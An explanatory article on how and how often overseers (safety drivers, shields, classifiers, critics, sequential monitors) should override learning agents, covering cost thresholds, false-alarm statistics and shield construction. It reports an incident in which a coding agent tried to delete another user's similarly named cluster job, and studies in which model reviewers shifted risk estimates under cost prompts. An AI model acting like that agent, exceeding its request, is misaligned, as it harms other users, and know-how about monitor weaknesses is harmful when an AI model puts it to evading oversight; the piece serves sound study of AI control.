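# When an overseer should override a learning agent, and how often is too often

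## What does it mean to override a learning agent?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and uses the results to adjust how it chooses. It may steer a car, move a robot arm or type commands into a computer. While it learns, and often long afterwards, an overseer can usually step in. The overseer may be a person, such as a safety driver, or a program, such as a filter that refuses certain commands or a second model that reads each action before it runs. To override the agent is to block, replace or stop what it was about to do.

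Overrides prevent harm, but they also take time and attention and change the experience from which the agent learns. An overseer who steps in at every doubt may end up with an agent that is slow or badly trained. How often to override therefore depends on the effect on learning as well as the risk of harm.

Most of the evidence comes from three settings. In shielded reinforcement learning, engineers use a model of the environment to compute a shield, a filter that removes or corrects unsafe actions while a program learns by trial and error. In automated driving, a person watches software drive and takes the controls when it drives badly or signals that the person should take over. With coding agents, a language model reads files and runs commands for a programmer, and either the programmer or a second model can refuse a command before it runs.

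People can also teach an agent without overriding it. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) separates demonstration (the human performs the task), intervention (the human steps in to prevent a catastrophe) and evaluation (the human judges how well the agent is doing). Only intervention is an override, although the same person may do all three in one session.

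### A small car and a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The network controlled the steering and speed of a modified Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater. A safety driver could take over at any moment, and doing so ended the attempt, so the override worked much like a stop button.

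In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the agent has at a given moment. For this car, that is one forward-facing camera image, the current speed and the current steering angle. An action is a steering angle, scaled from −1 to 1, together with a target speed. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number whose total it tries to increase. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward. An episode is one run, from the start of the road until the driver takes over.

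Learning means changing the policy so that the expected sum of future rewards grows. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the car's discount factor was 0.9.

Nobody gave this agent a rule against leaving the lane. That information reaches it through the safety driver, because a takeover cuts off the supply of reward. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from action $a$ in state $s$, and it corrects the estimate towards

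$$r + \gamma(1-d)\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would choose there, and $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. When the driver takes over, $d$ becomes 1 and everything after the first term vanishes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each step of driving earns a reward of 1. A drive that never ends is worth 10. A state three steps before a takeover is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The actions that led there now have low estimates, and the policy moves away from them.

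### Four kinds of override

The simplest override is a block, in which the overseer refuses the agent's proposed action and puts nothing in its place. This suits a coding agent because its work can usually wait. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model classifier that examines risky commands from the coding agent Claude Code before they run. Anthropic illustrated what the classifier should block with an incident in which a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

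A block can also come before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and another that corrects an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. It isn't obvious when the first version has overridden the agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) says the shield interferes when the list omits the action the agent would have taken without restrictions. That seems the right convention, because otherwise a list that leaves out fifty actions the agent would never have taken would count as fifty overrides.

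A moving car is always steering in some direction, so an overseer who blocks an action has to supply another in its place. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built such a scheme for agents learning Atari video games. A human watched every frame. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, such as moving the paddle in Pong into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen, the human sent a safe action to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty in place of the usual reward. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert, so the human needed no skill at the game. Many real failures can't be averted this way, because the decisive mistake may come long before the danger is visible.

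In the Twizy, the safety driver overrides the agent by stopping the episode. This doesn't show the agent a better action to copy, and a human must then return the car to a valid starting position. Anthropic's system similarly stops a coding agent after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, and passes the decision to a human, which is called escalation. If there is no user interface for asking a human, the system ends the process.

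Finally, the overseer can take control temporarily. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a human operator monitors each robot, takes over when it needs correcting, and then lets it resume. The operator doesn't have to decide when to switch control. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a monitor that scores the robot's camera view and proposed movements, transfers control to the operator when the scores fail a calibrated test, and returns control when the robot's proposals pass again.

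Road vehicles have both arrangements. A test driver, whom California's Department of Motor Vehicles defines as a person physically in the driver's seat, can act on their own judgement. Some commercial systems instead rely on a user who waits for a request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry on the "dynamic driving task" (DDT) in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the standard definition of this user: a qualified person, able to drive, who is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to its evident failures.

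Overriding a robot can be a matter of degree, because the human and the robot's policy can share control at a given instant. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), on two-armed robots with dexterous hands, has a full takeover mode and a "copilot" mode in which the policy stays in charge and the human's movements add small corrections. In copilot mode, the robot executes a weighted blend of the two inputs, and the weights set how much authority the human has.

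### When the agent learns from an override

Overrides are hard to avoid during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions other than its current best guess. Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the Twizy's driving to make it explore, and had to balance that noise against the comfort of the safety driver, who found some kinds easier to anticipate than others. The usual assumption that an agent stops changing once it is deployed is only partly right.

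Even in training, an agent learns nothing from an override unless the designers connect it to the learning procedure. In the Twizy's training runs, but not its test runs, a takeover led to an update of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Sometimes the driver took over through no fault of the policy, because another motorist wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues then used an "undo" command to discard the episode and restore the network to its earlier condition. Without that command, the agent would have received the same signal for meeting other traffic as for leaving its lane.

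Some overseers remain in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues intend their shield to act during both learning and execution. In the Atari scheme, a classifier called the "Blocker", trained on the human's decisions, permanently replaces the human after a few hours.

Overrides of deployed robots often become training data. *AutoIntervene* repeatedly records the segments in which the operator had control, updates the policy on them, and redeploys it to collect more. *Learning from Fleet Experience* stores each successful run in full and labels every frame by who supplied the action, but uses only actions from human takeovers as examples to imitate. It also filters out actions close to the handover, when an operator may hesitate or jerk the controls.

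A coding agent can respond to an override without a change to its weights. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks a command, the agent receives a tool result containing the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. This text becomes part of the agent's context, the running record that the model reads before each step, so the agent may behave differently for the rest of the session. A new session starts from the same weights, without that text.

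Developers can also train coding models on users' responses in deployment, so a user who rejects a poor suggestion plays a small part in training the next model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process at the code editor Cursor that turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of such a reward for a model that suggests edits: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing.

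### Checking is not overriding

How often an overseer "intervenes" can mean how often the overseer examines an action (a check) or how often the overseer changes what happens (an override). An approval prompt is a check, and it results in an override if the user refuses the action but not if they click "approve."

Overseers can check far more often than they override. The human in the Atari experiments checked every frame but overrode only the catastrophic actions. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users write "deny" rules, which block an action outright, and "ask" rules, which guarantee a check by prompting the user to approve or reject the action.

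Checks can also come in layers. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits files inside the project without a classifier check. Most other actions go through a fast first stage that leans towards blocking. A flag from this stage doesn't block an action by itself, but sends it to a slower second stage that reasons about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would replace routine prompts for new sessions on several plans from August 2026. The change moves much of the checking from the person to a model. A user who sees far fewer prompts can't tell from that alone whether the agent is refused less often.

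Checks and overrides also have different downsides. A check takes up the overseer's attention even when nothing is wrong, and many requests for approval can cause approval fatigue, in which people review each one less carefully. An override interrupts the agent and may change what it learns.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands and an overseer checks them all. The numbers here are invented.

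| | Harmful if run | Harmless if run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overridden | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Let through | 5 | 950 | 955 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The override rate is 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%. The 30 harmless commands that the overseer stopped are false alarms, and the 5 harmful ones it let through are misses.

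These percentages are easy to confuse because their denominators differ. Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of benign actions that the classifier blocks, which here is 30 out of 980, or about 3%. For the same overseer, 30 of the 45 overrides, or two thirds, were false alarms. The false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions let through, is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

The overseer has at best an estimate of the risk when it decides, so it can't be sure which column a command belongs in. It overrides the command when the estimate passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold moves both harmful and harmless commands from the second row to the first, and where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

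A low override rate doesn't prove that an agent is good. If the 45 overrides fell to 20, the overseer might have raised 25 fewer false alarms while still catching all 15 harmful commands, or it might have started missing most of the harmful ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, likewise notes that fewer interventions need not indicate improvement if failures increase. The top row of the table is also partly guesswork, because nobody observes what a stopped command would have done, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the override was necessary. It helps to record the proposed action separately from the executed one, as the survey recommends.

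The override rate also depends on the unit used. If the 1,000 commands are divided into 50 sessions of 20, the 45 overrides give a rate of 4.5% per action however they are distributed. But 90% of sessions contain an override if each falls in a different session, and 6% do if all 45 fall in three sessions. Official definitions can also combine different events. The 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* used "disengagement" both for a deactivation after a detected failure of the technology and for a test driver's takeover when safe operation required it.

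### Three meanings of "minimal"

Engineers often want an overseer to interfere as little as possible, which can mean at least three things: the fewest overrides, the smallest change to each action, or the fewest forbidden actions.

As the small car drifts towards the edge of the road, one overseer nudges the steering slightly on twenty successive steps. Another waits until the last safe moment and turns the wheel hard, once. The second overrides less often but makes a larger change. It also forbids less, since it rules out only those actions from which the car could not recover. But an overseer that forbids less may still override more often. If the policy keeps heading for the edge, the permissive overseer may have to act repeatedly, whereas a stricter one that took control for ten seconds and put the car back in the middle of the lane might act less often.

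Alshiekh and colleagues use "minimum interference" to mean forbidding as little as possible, so their shield rules out an action only if it could endanger safety. Cano Córdoba compares shields by the situations in which they would interfere with a given agent, and prefers a safe shield that interferes only where every other safe shield would too. He points out that this treats all interferences as equally important. As an alternative, he suggests giving each one a numerical penalty and minimising the total. If every override has the same penalty, this minimises the expected number of overrides. His comparison by situation also ignores the size of the correction, so two shields that overwrite exactly the same actions count as equivalent even if one replaces a bad steering angle with a slightly better one and the other slams on the brakes.

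## How likely must a failure be before an override pays?

Assigning a penalty to each override also lets us work out when one is worth making. For a single action, let $p$ be the probability that it causes a failure, $L$ the loss if it does, $C$ the penalty for a false alarm, and $e$ the probability that an override prevents the loss when the action would have caused a failure.

Letting the action run has an expected cost of $pL$. Overriding it can go wrong in two ways. With probability $1-p$ the action was harmless and the override wasted $C$. With probability $p$ the danger was real, but the override still fails to prevent the loss a fraction $1-e$ of the time. Overriding is cheaper when

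$$(1-p)C + p(1-e)L < pL.$$

Subtracting $p(1-e)L$ from both sides leaves $(1-p)C < peL$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C}{C+eL}.$$

Suppose a failure is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so $L = 50$ and $C = 1$. If overrides always work, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If they work half the time, it is 1/26, or about 3.8%. An overseer following this rule will often stop actions that are probably fine. At the 2% threshold, overrides are still worth making even though 50 out of 51 are false alarms.

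The rule counts $C$ only for false alarms. If a justified override takes as much time and attention as a false alarm, the threshold becomes $C/(eL)$, which is barely different here (2% instead of 1.96%). A bigger simplification is that the rule treats the action as a one-off. $C$ also has to include any effect of the override on the agent's later behaviour, which is much harder to estimate.

### When the override does the damage

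An overseer that predicts failures well can still be bad at preventing them, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic to estimate, at each step, the probability that an agent's run would end in failure. When the estimate passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

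The critic predicted failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Given a random failing case and a random successful one, it rated the failing case as riskier 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Yet adding the critic cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of would-be failures that the overseer turns into successes, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of would-be successes that it ruins. If the agent alone fails on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the overseer changes the success rate by $pr - (1-p)d$, which is positive only when

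$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

This is the one-step rule applied to whole tasks, with $d$ in place of $C$ and $r$ in place of $eL$. For the agent that collapsed, disruption outweighed recovery by 7.3 to 1, so the threshold was about 88%, but the agent was failing on only 36% of tasks. In a 50-task pilot with another agent on simulated household chores, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, for a threshold of 82%. That agent failed 89% of the time, so overrides should have helped a little. Over the full 202 tasks, they raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

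Even if the critic had predicted perfectly which question-answering runs would fail, scores would have risen by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents recovered so poorly from being interrupted. The one agent tested with different critic cut-offs scored below its unassisted level at every cut-off between 40% and 90%.

This pessimism does not carry over to dangerous actions. A failure in these experiments is a wrong answer, which is just as bad as a right answer that the overseer spoiled. With $L$ and $C$ that close together, the threshold is bound to be high. By contrast, refusing to let a coding agent delete a database reliably prevents the deletion, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

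### Rare failures

Because most actions of a working agent are harmless, even an accurate overseer can be wrong in most of its overrides. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the overseer stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it stops 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 overrides, about 8%, are right.

| Harmful actions | Caught | Harmless actions stopped | Overrides that are right |
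|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

Catching nearly all the harmful actions hardly changes the last column, but a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate changes it a lot. All of these figures are assumptions, and the base rate is often the hardest to estimate. Approval fatigue can also change a human overseer's error rates over time.

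With $L = 50$ and $C = 1$, 8% is high enough to justify overriding, because it is well above the 2% threshold. The 90 correct overrides prevent 4,500 units of loss, and the 999 false alarms cause 999. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the same overseer prevents 450 units of loss and causes about 1,000, so it would be better to have no overseer.

The break-even point is easier to find using odds. The one-step rule is to override when the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, exceed $C/(eL)$, which here is 1 to 50. This overseer flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. A flag is therefore worth acting on if the odds of harm before the flag were higher than 1 to 4,500.

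### Waiting for better evidence

So far the overseer has had to decide immediately. Often it can instead let the agent take another step and look again. Waiting usually improves the estimate of $p$, but it can lower $e$ because the damage may have started by then.

If a run has a 5% chance of failure, again with $L = 50$ and $C = 1$, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.5. Overriding immediately, while an override is certain to work, has an expected loss of 0.95, because 95% of the time it is a false alarm. If the overseer will know for sure after one more step whether the run is going wrong, but an override will then work only with probability $e'$, waiting avoids all the false alarms and has an expected loss of $2.5(1-e')$. This is better than overriding immediately if $e'$ is above 0.62. If the extra step gives only a strong hint, flagging 90% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, the late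 override has to work at least 73% of the time for waiting to be better.

Whether anyone can reverse the next step therefore matters a great deal. A web search leaves nothing to repair, so $e'$ stays close to $e$. Deleting the only copy of a file reduces $e'$ to zero, so it doesn't help the overseer to become certain afterwards.

An estimate of $p$ can be much better at the end of a run than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, none of the warning signs the researchers measured had an average AUROC above 0.60, not much better than a coin flip. The model's stated confidence at the final step reached an AUROC of 0.85.

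Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent with low confidence at step 10 may be following a line of search that it will drop at step 12. Li and colleagues also compared two kinds of overseer. One makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dips, while the other lets it finish and restarts it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three benchmarks they tried. That fits the arithmetic, since the only harm from a late override here is some wasted searches.

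Command-line work differs because commands change files. Halfway through these tasks, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Earlier warning is useful here because waiting is also more likely to do harm.

Experiments by Vasudev and colleagues also suggest that an overseer should wait before overriding, at least on easy tasks. Nearly all the harm their critic did came from overrides in the first two steps, when the agent was about to get the answer right. With a crude rule of never overriding before the sixth step, one agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 54% with the critic at its best cut-off and 57% with no overseer.

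### Checking at every step

An overseer that can wait will usually check repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check independently has a 1% chance of raising one, a harmless run checked 50 times has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence and limiting the false-alarm rate for the whole run, however long it lasts. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes one for language-model agents. After each step, a verifier (a model that judges the agent's progress) produces a score. Let $M_t$ be the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing run, divided by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. It starts at 1 and rises when the scores look more like those of a failing run.

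If the run is good, $M_t$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler playing a fair game. It goes up and down but has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts such a game with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. An overseer that acts only when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore stops at most a fraction $\alpha$ of good runs, no matter how often it checks.

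Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from past runs. They then record the highest estimated ratio that each run in a separate batch of successful runs reached, and set the cut-off at a level that few of them exceeded. This procedure needs at least 59 successful runs to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

A limit on false alarms isn't the same thing as the cost rule, but the two are easy to connect. Multiplying the odds of failure at the start of the run by $M_t$ gives the odds now. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, and $L = 50$, $C = 1$ and $e = 1$, the odds pass the threshold of 1 to 50 when $M_t$ is about 20. That happens to match a false-alarm limit of 5%. If 1 run in 100 fails, $M_t$ only has to reach 2, and an overseer with a 5% limit would hold back for much too long. (This comparison ignores any benefit from waiting.)

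### Learn then Bet

Sadhuka and colleagues take the verifier as given, while *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also learns what to watch for. Its monitor uses yes-or-no observations, such as whether the current tool call failed or whether the agent has tried the same action before. Each rule joins several of these with "and", and the monitor fires if any rule holds. A search procedure looks for rules that hold persistently in failed runs and less often in successful ones.

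A single firing means very little. In the experiment, which used a small coding agent on real software issues, the chosen monitor could fire on up to 68% of the steps of a typical successful run. The overseer therefore bets, in effect, that the monitor will fire more often than some reference rate $q$. Write $X_s = 1$ if the monitor fires at step $s$ and $X_s = 0$ if it doesn't. The evidence after $t$ steps is

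$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(\lambda X_s)}{1-q+q\exp(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the stake. The overseer steps in at the first moment, within a fixed window of steps, when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. This moment is called the stopping time.

The experiment had $q = 0.78$, $\lambda \approx 0.33$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so the evidence had to reach 100. The evidence grows by 6.6% at each step where the monitor fires and shrinks by 23% at each step where it doesn't, so one step without a firing cancels about four firings. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100.

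Chen and colleagues prove bounds on two probabilities: that the overseer stops a run which would have succeeded, and that it misses a run which would have failed. The proofs assume that future runs resemble past ones of the same kind, and that what the monitor learns doesn't depend too heavily on any single training run. A smaller $\alpha$ tightens the first bound and loosens the second. The false-alarm rate can still exceed $\alpha$, because the first bound also allows for unusual successful runs and the limits of the training data. In the test, with $\alpha$ at 1%, the overseer stopped 3 of the 22 successful runs, or about 14%, though 22 runs are too few for a precise estimate.

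It also stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs, so 29 of its 32 stops, about 91%, were correct. That is only about 9 points better than stopping runs at random, which would have been right 82% of the time because this agent failed on 82% of the tasks.

The method can't distinguish between runs with identical monitor evidence, even if only one is failing. In two of the stopped runs, the monitor fired at every step, so the overseer stopped both at step 73. One was a genuine failure, in which the agent kept retrying an edit to text that wasn't in the file. In the other, the agent had made the change it needed by step 19 and went on testing and searching the documentation.

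The guarantees don't cover whether stepping in helps. Chen and colleagues say this depends on the application and on what the overseer does next, such as ending the run or passing it to a stronger model. In their experiment, the overseer ended the run. This saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text the model reads and writes) and raised the share of finished runs that were correct from 18% to 22%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. So $e$ is high if the loss that matters is wasted computing or bad code reaching a user, but zero if the loss is an unsolved task, because ending a run cannot solve the task.

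### A budget is a price

People who can't say what an override costs can sometimes say how many they are willing to put up with. The problem then is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected number of overrides at or below a budget $B$. The standard method is to introduce a number $\mu \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \mu\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{number of overrides}] - B).$$

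For a fixed $\mu$, this amounts to charging $\mu$ for every override, justified or not. An override is then worth making only if its expected benefit, $peL - (1-p)C$, is greater than $\mu$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C+\mu}{C+eL}.$$

With $L = 50$, $C = 1$ and $e = 1$, a price of zero gives the old threshold of 2%, and a price of 4 raises it to about 10%. A tighter budget means a higher price, and the price is zero if the overseer would have stayed within the budget anyway. The price also measures what a slightly larger budget would be worth, which is useful when someone has picked the budget by feel.

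Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, tried both soft and hard limits on overrides. In their work, a human pilot acts and a program can replace the pilot's input, which reverses the usual roles. They wanted few overrides because people who need assistance, for example to play a video game, still like to feel in control.

With the soft limit, the program pays a penalty for each override and adjusts the penalty as it learns. If $c$ is the permitted override rate per step, $I$ is 1 when an override occurs and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a small step size, the update is

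$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,(c - I).$$

Suppose the permitted rate is one override every ten steps. Each override raises the penalty for overriding by $0.9\eta$, and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so the penalty holds steady only when overrides occur on a tenth of the steps. Tan and colleagues don't discount later rewards in this method, because discounting would reduce the effective penalty as the episode goes on.

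With the hard limit, the program starts each episode with a fixed number of overrides and tracks how many remain. Once it has none left, the pilot's input always goes through. Each override still carries a penalty, but the penalty now changes during the episode. It equals the difference between the program's expected performance with the overrides it has left and with one fewer. The last override may be well worth saving early in a descent, but there is no reason to save it just before touchdown.

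Tan and colleagues tested these methods on a lunar-landing game and on Super Mario Bros., using programs in place of human players. One simulated pilot did nothing, and another had an 80% chance of repeating its previous action. The new methods did better on both score and intervention rate than an earlier method that needed a hand-tuned tolerance for the pilot's mistakes.

A hard limit on overrides suits a game better than a safety system, because once the overseer has used its last override, it can't stop the next catastrophe. Claude Code's limit on refusals avoids this problem because reaching it interrupts the agent rather than switching off the overseer.

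### Bad estimates and disputed costs

The one-step rule needs a calibrated estimate of risk, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the actions rated at a 10% risk of failure do fail. Language models are often poorly calibrated. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, the models' average confidence halfway through was 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time. An overseer who relied on those confidence figures would put the average risk of failure at 23% when it was 69%.

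A score can rank actions well and still be badly calibrated. Past outcomes can often help correct it, but low thresholds are hard to check. Among 100 actions that an overseer gives a 2% chance of failure, zero to four failures would be unsurprising, so the count would do little to distinguish a true risk of 1% from one of 3%.

A subtler problem arises when the same model estimates the risk and makes the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four language-model reviewers to judge 720 proposed code changes (patches), two for each of 360 software issues. One patch in each pair had passed its tests and the other had failed. Each reviewer gave a probability of failure and then accepted or rejected the patch. In some prompts, both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. In others, accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting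 a good one, and the prompt included the threshold that follows from the one-step rule with $e = 1$, which is 1/11, or about 9%.

Changing the costs should move the threshold but not the probability. Instead, the reported probabilities for the same patches shifted by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of this was ordinary variation between answers, but for three of the four reviewers the shift was clearly larger than that. Three reviewers reported lower risks on average when bad patches were costlier, so the shift can't be explained simply by greater caution. One reviewer often gave the threshold itself as its estimate.

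The resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. If accepting a bad patch costs 10 and rejecting a good one costs 1, a reviewer that rejects everything loses 1 per issue. The four reviewers lost between 1.4 and 3.7. Kudum and colleagues reduced the losses to between 1.0 and 1.1 by taking the probabilities the same reviewers had given under equal costs and applying the 9% threshold in ordinary code. That is a good reason to ask a model only for the risk and leave the costs out of the prompt.

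Even so, the improved version accepted almost no patches and did no better than rejecting them all. Kudum and colleagues also built a more careful system, in which a second model scored each patch and a program combined the two scores. This system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches when the two kinds of error carried equal penalties, but none when the ratio was ten to one.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the rule. Half of the patches in the benchmark were bad by design, so a patch needed strong evidence in its favour for its risk to fall below 9%. If only 5% of patches were bad, and good and bad patches each looked as they did before, a patch with a 50% risk in the benchmark would have a 5% risk, and the same rule would accept it. The rule stopped everything because of the base rate and the weak evidence as much as because of the cost ratio.

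People may also disagree about how much harm each error does, partly because false alarms and misses often affect different people. A programmer who wants a cluster job cancelled loses a minute if the overseer blocks the command. A colleague whose job the agent deletes by mistake may lose a week of work. Only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold, and a dispute about it matters less often than one might expect. With $e = 1$, raising $L/C$ from 25 to 100 lowers the threshold from 3.8% to 1%, which changes the decision only for actions with a risk between those figures.

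The rule is harder to apply when the ratio is extreme. If a failure is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should stop any action with a risk above one in a million, and no estimate discussed here is nearly precise enough to show that a risk is below that level. The rule then recommends stopping everything, so $C$ must include all the work the agent would have done, not just the loss from an occasional interruption. Reducing $L$, for example by keeping backups or running the agent on a copy of the data, may take less effort than continuing to look for a better threshold.

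## How can a shield override only when it must?

The cost rule doesn't help much when nobody can estimate a small risk precisely enough. A shield can sometimes avoid this problem, because the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't need probabilities. It starts from a rule that the agent must never break and a rough model of the environment, and finds the actions after which the agent can still keep the rule forever.

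### From a rule to a game

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds to limit wear.

The first step is to write the rule as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states based on what happens each second. For the valve, the states record how recently the valve changed, and a change that comes too soon leads to an error state. This works for rules of the form "something bad never happens", because any violation shows up after a finite time.

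The second step is to write an abstraction, another automaton that describes what the environment can do. For the tank, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The abstraction omits the heater's energy use because that doesn't affect safety. It must include everything that can really happen, but may also include things that can't.

The third step combines the two automata into a game. One player chooses the agent's actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses among the responses that the abstraction allows. The opponent wins if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

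The fourth step finds the states from which the agent's side can always win. Let $W_0$ be all the states that don't already break the rule, and repeatedly strike out any state where the opponent could force the play off the list:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for some action, every possible next state is in } W_k \,\}.$$

The number of states is finite, so the list eventually stops shrinking. The remaining states form the winning set $W$. In each state of $W$, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in $W$.

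For the tank, the resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none might flow out. From 94 litres, that would fill the tank.

### Two moves from the pit

The same procedure is easy to follow by hand on a small grid.

| | | parcel | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1: floor | 2: floor | 3: ice | 4: pit |

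A robot starts in cell 1 and has to fetch the parcel from the dry cell above the ice. It can move in four directions or stay put. On the ice, whatever it does, it may slide one cell east.

$W_0$ contains every cell except the pit. The first round removes cell 3, because every action there could end in the pit. The second round removes nothing, since the robot can safely stay in any of the other cells. The shield therefore blocks "east" in cell 2, when the pit is still two moves away. An overseer that looked only one move ahead would let the robot onto the ice and then have no safe action to allow.

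Suppose the ice had a handrail that the robot could always use to pull itself back to cell 2. Cell 3 would then stay in the winning set, and the shield would allow the step onto the ice. Once there, the robot could only use the rail.

### A list or a correction

A shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions works only with a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to that list. A shield that corrects the agent's choice works with any learning algorithm, and with a policy that has finished training, but it requires a way to pick the replacement action.

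When the shield overrides the agent, Alshiekh and colleagues have it use an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each state. They also suggest letting the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can take the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly choose replacement actions at random or from a fixed backup controller, ignoring how each safe action affects later performance. Their shield simulates safe futures before choosing an action. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

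### What the theorems promise

The correctness theorem guarantees that, as long as the environment does only what the abstraction allows, no run of the agent, shield and environment together breaks the rule, and the agent always has at least one action available.

The proof is by induction. The run starts in $W$. Every state in $W$ has an action that leads only to states in $W$, because the procedure removed any state without one. The shield allows only such actions, so the run stays in $W$, which contains no state that breaks the rule. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the guarantee covers even an untrained agent.

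Alshiekh and colleagues prove in their minimal-interference theorem that, for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk of breaking the rule, and no later behaviour can remove that risk. They prove this by building an environment in which every response that the abstraction allows is equally likely. The shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation in a finite number of moves, and in this environment any finite sequence of the opponent's moves has some chance of occurring.

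The real environment may be safer than the abstraction describes. If cell 3 is dry floor that the abstraction wrongly describes as ice, blocking "east" is pointless, but the theorem still holds. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of overrides.

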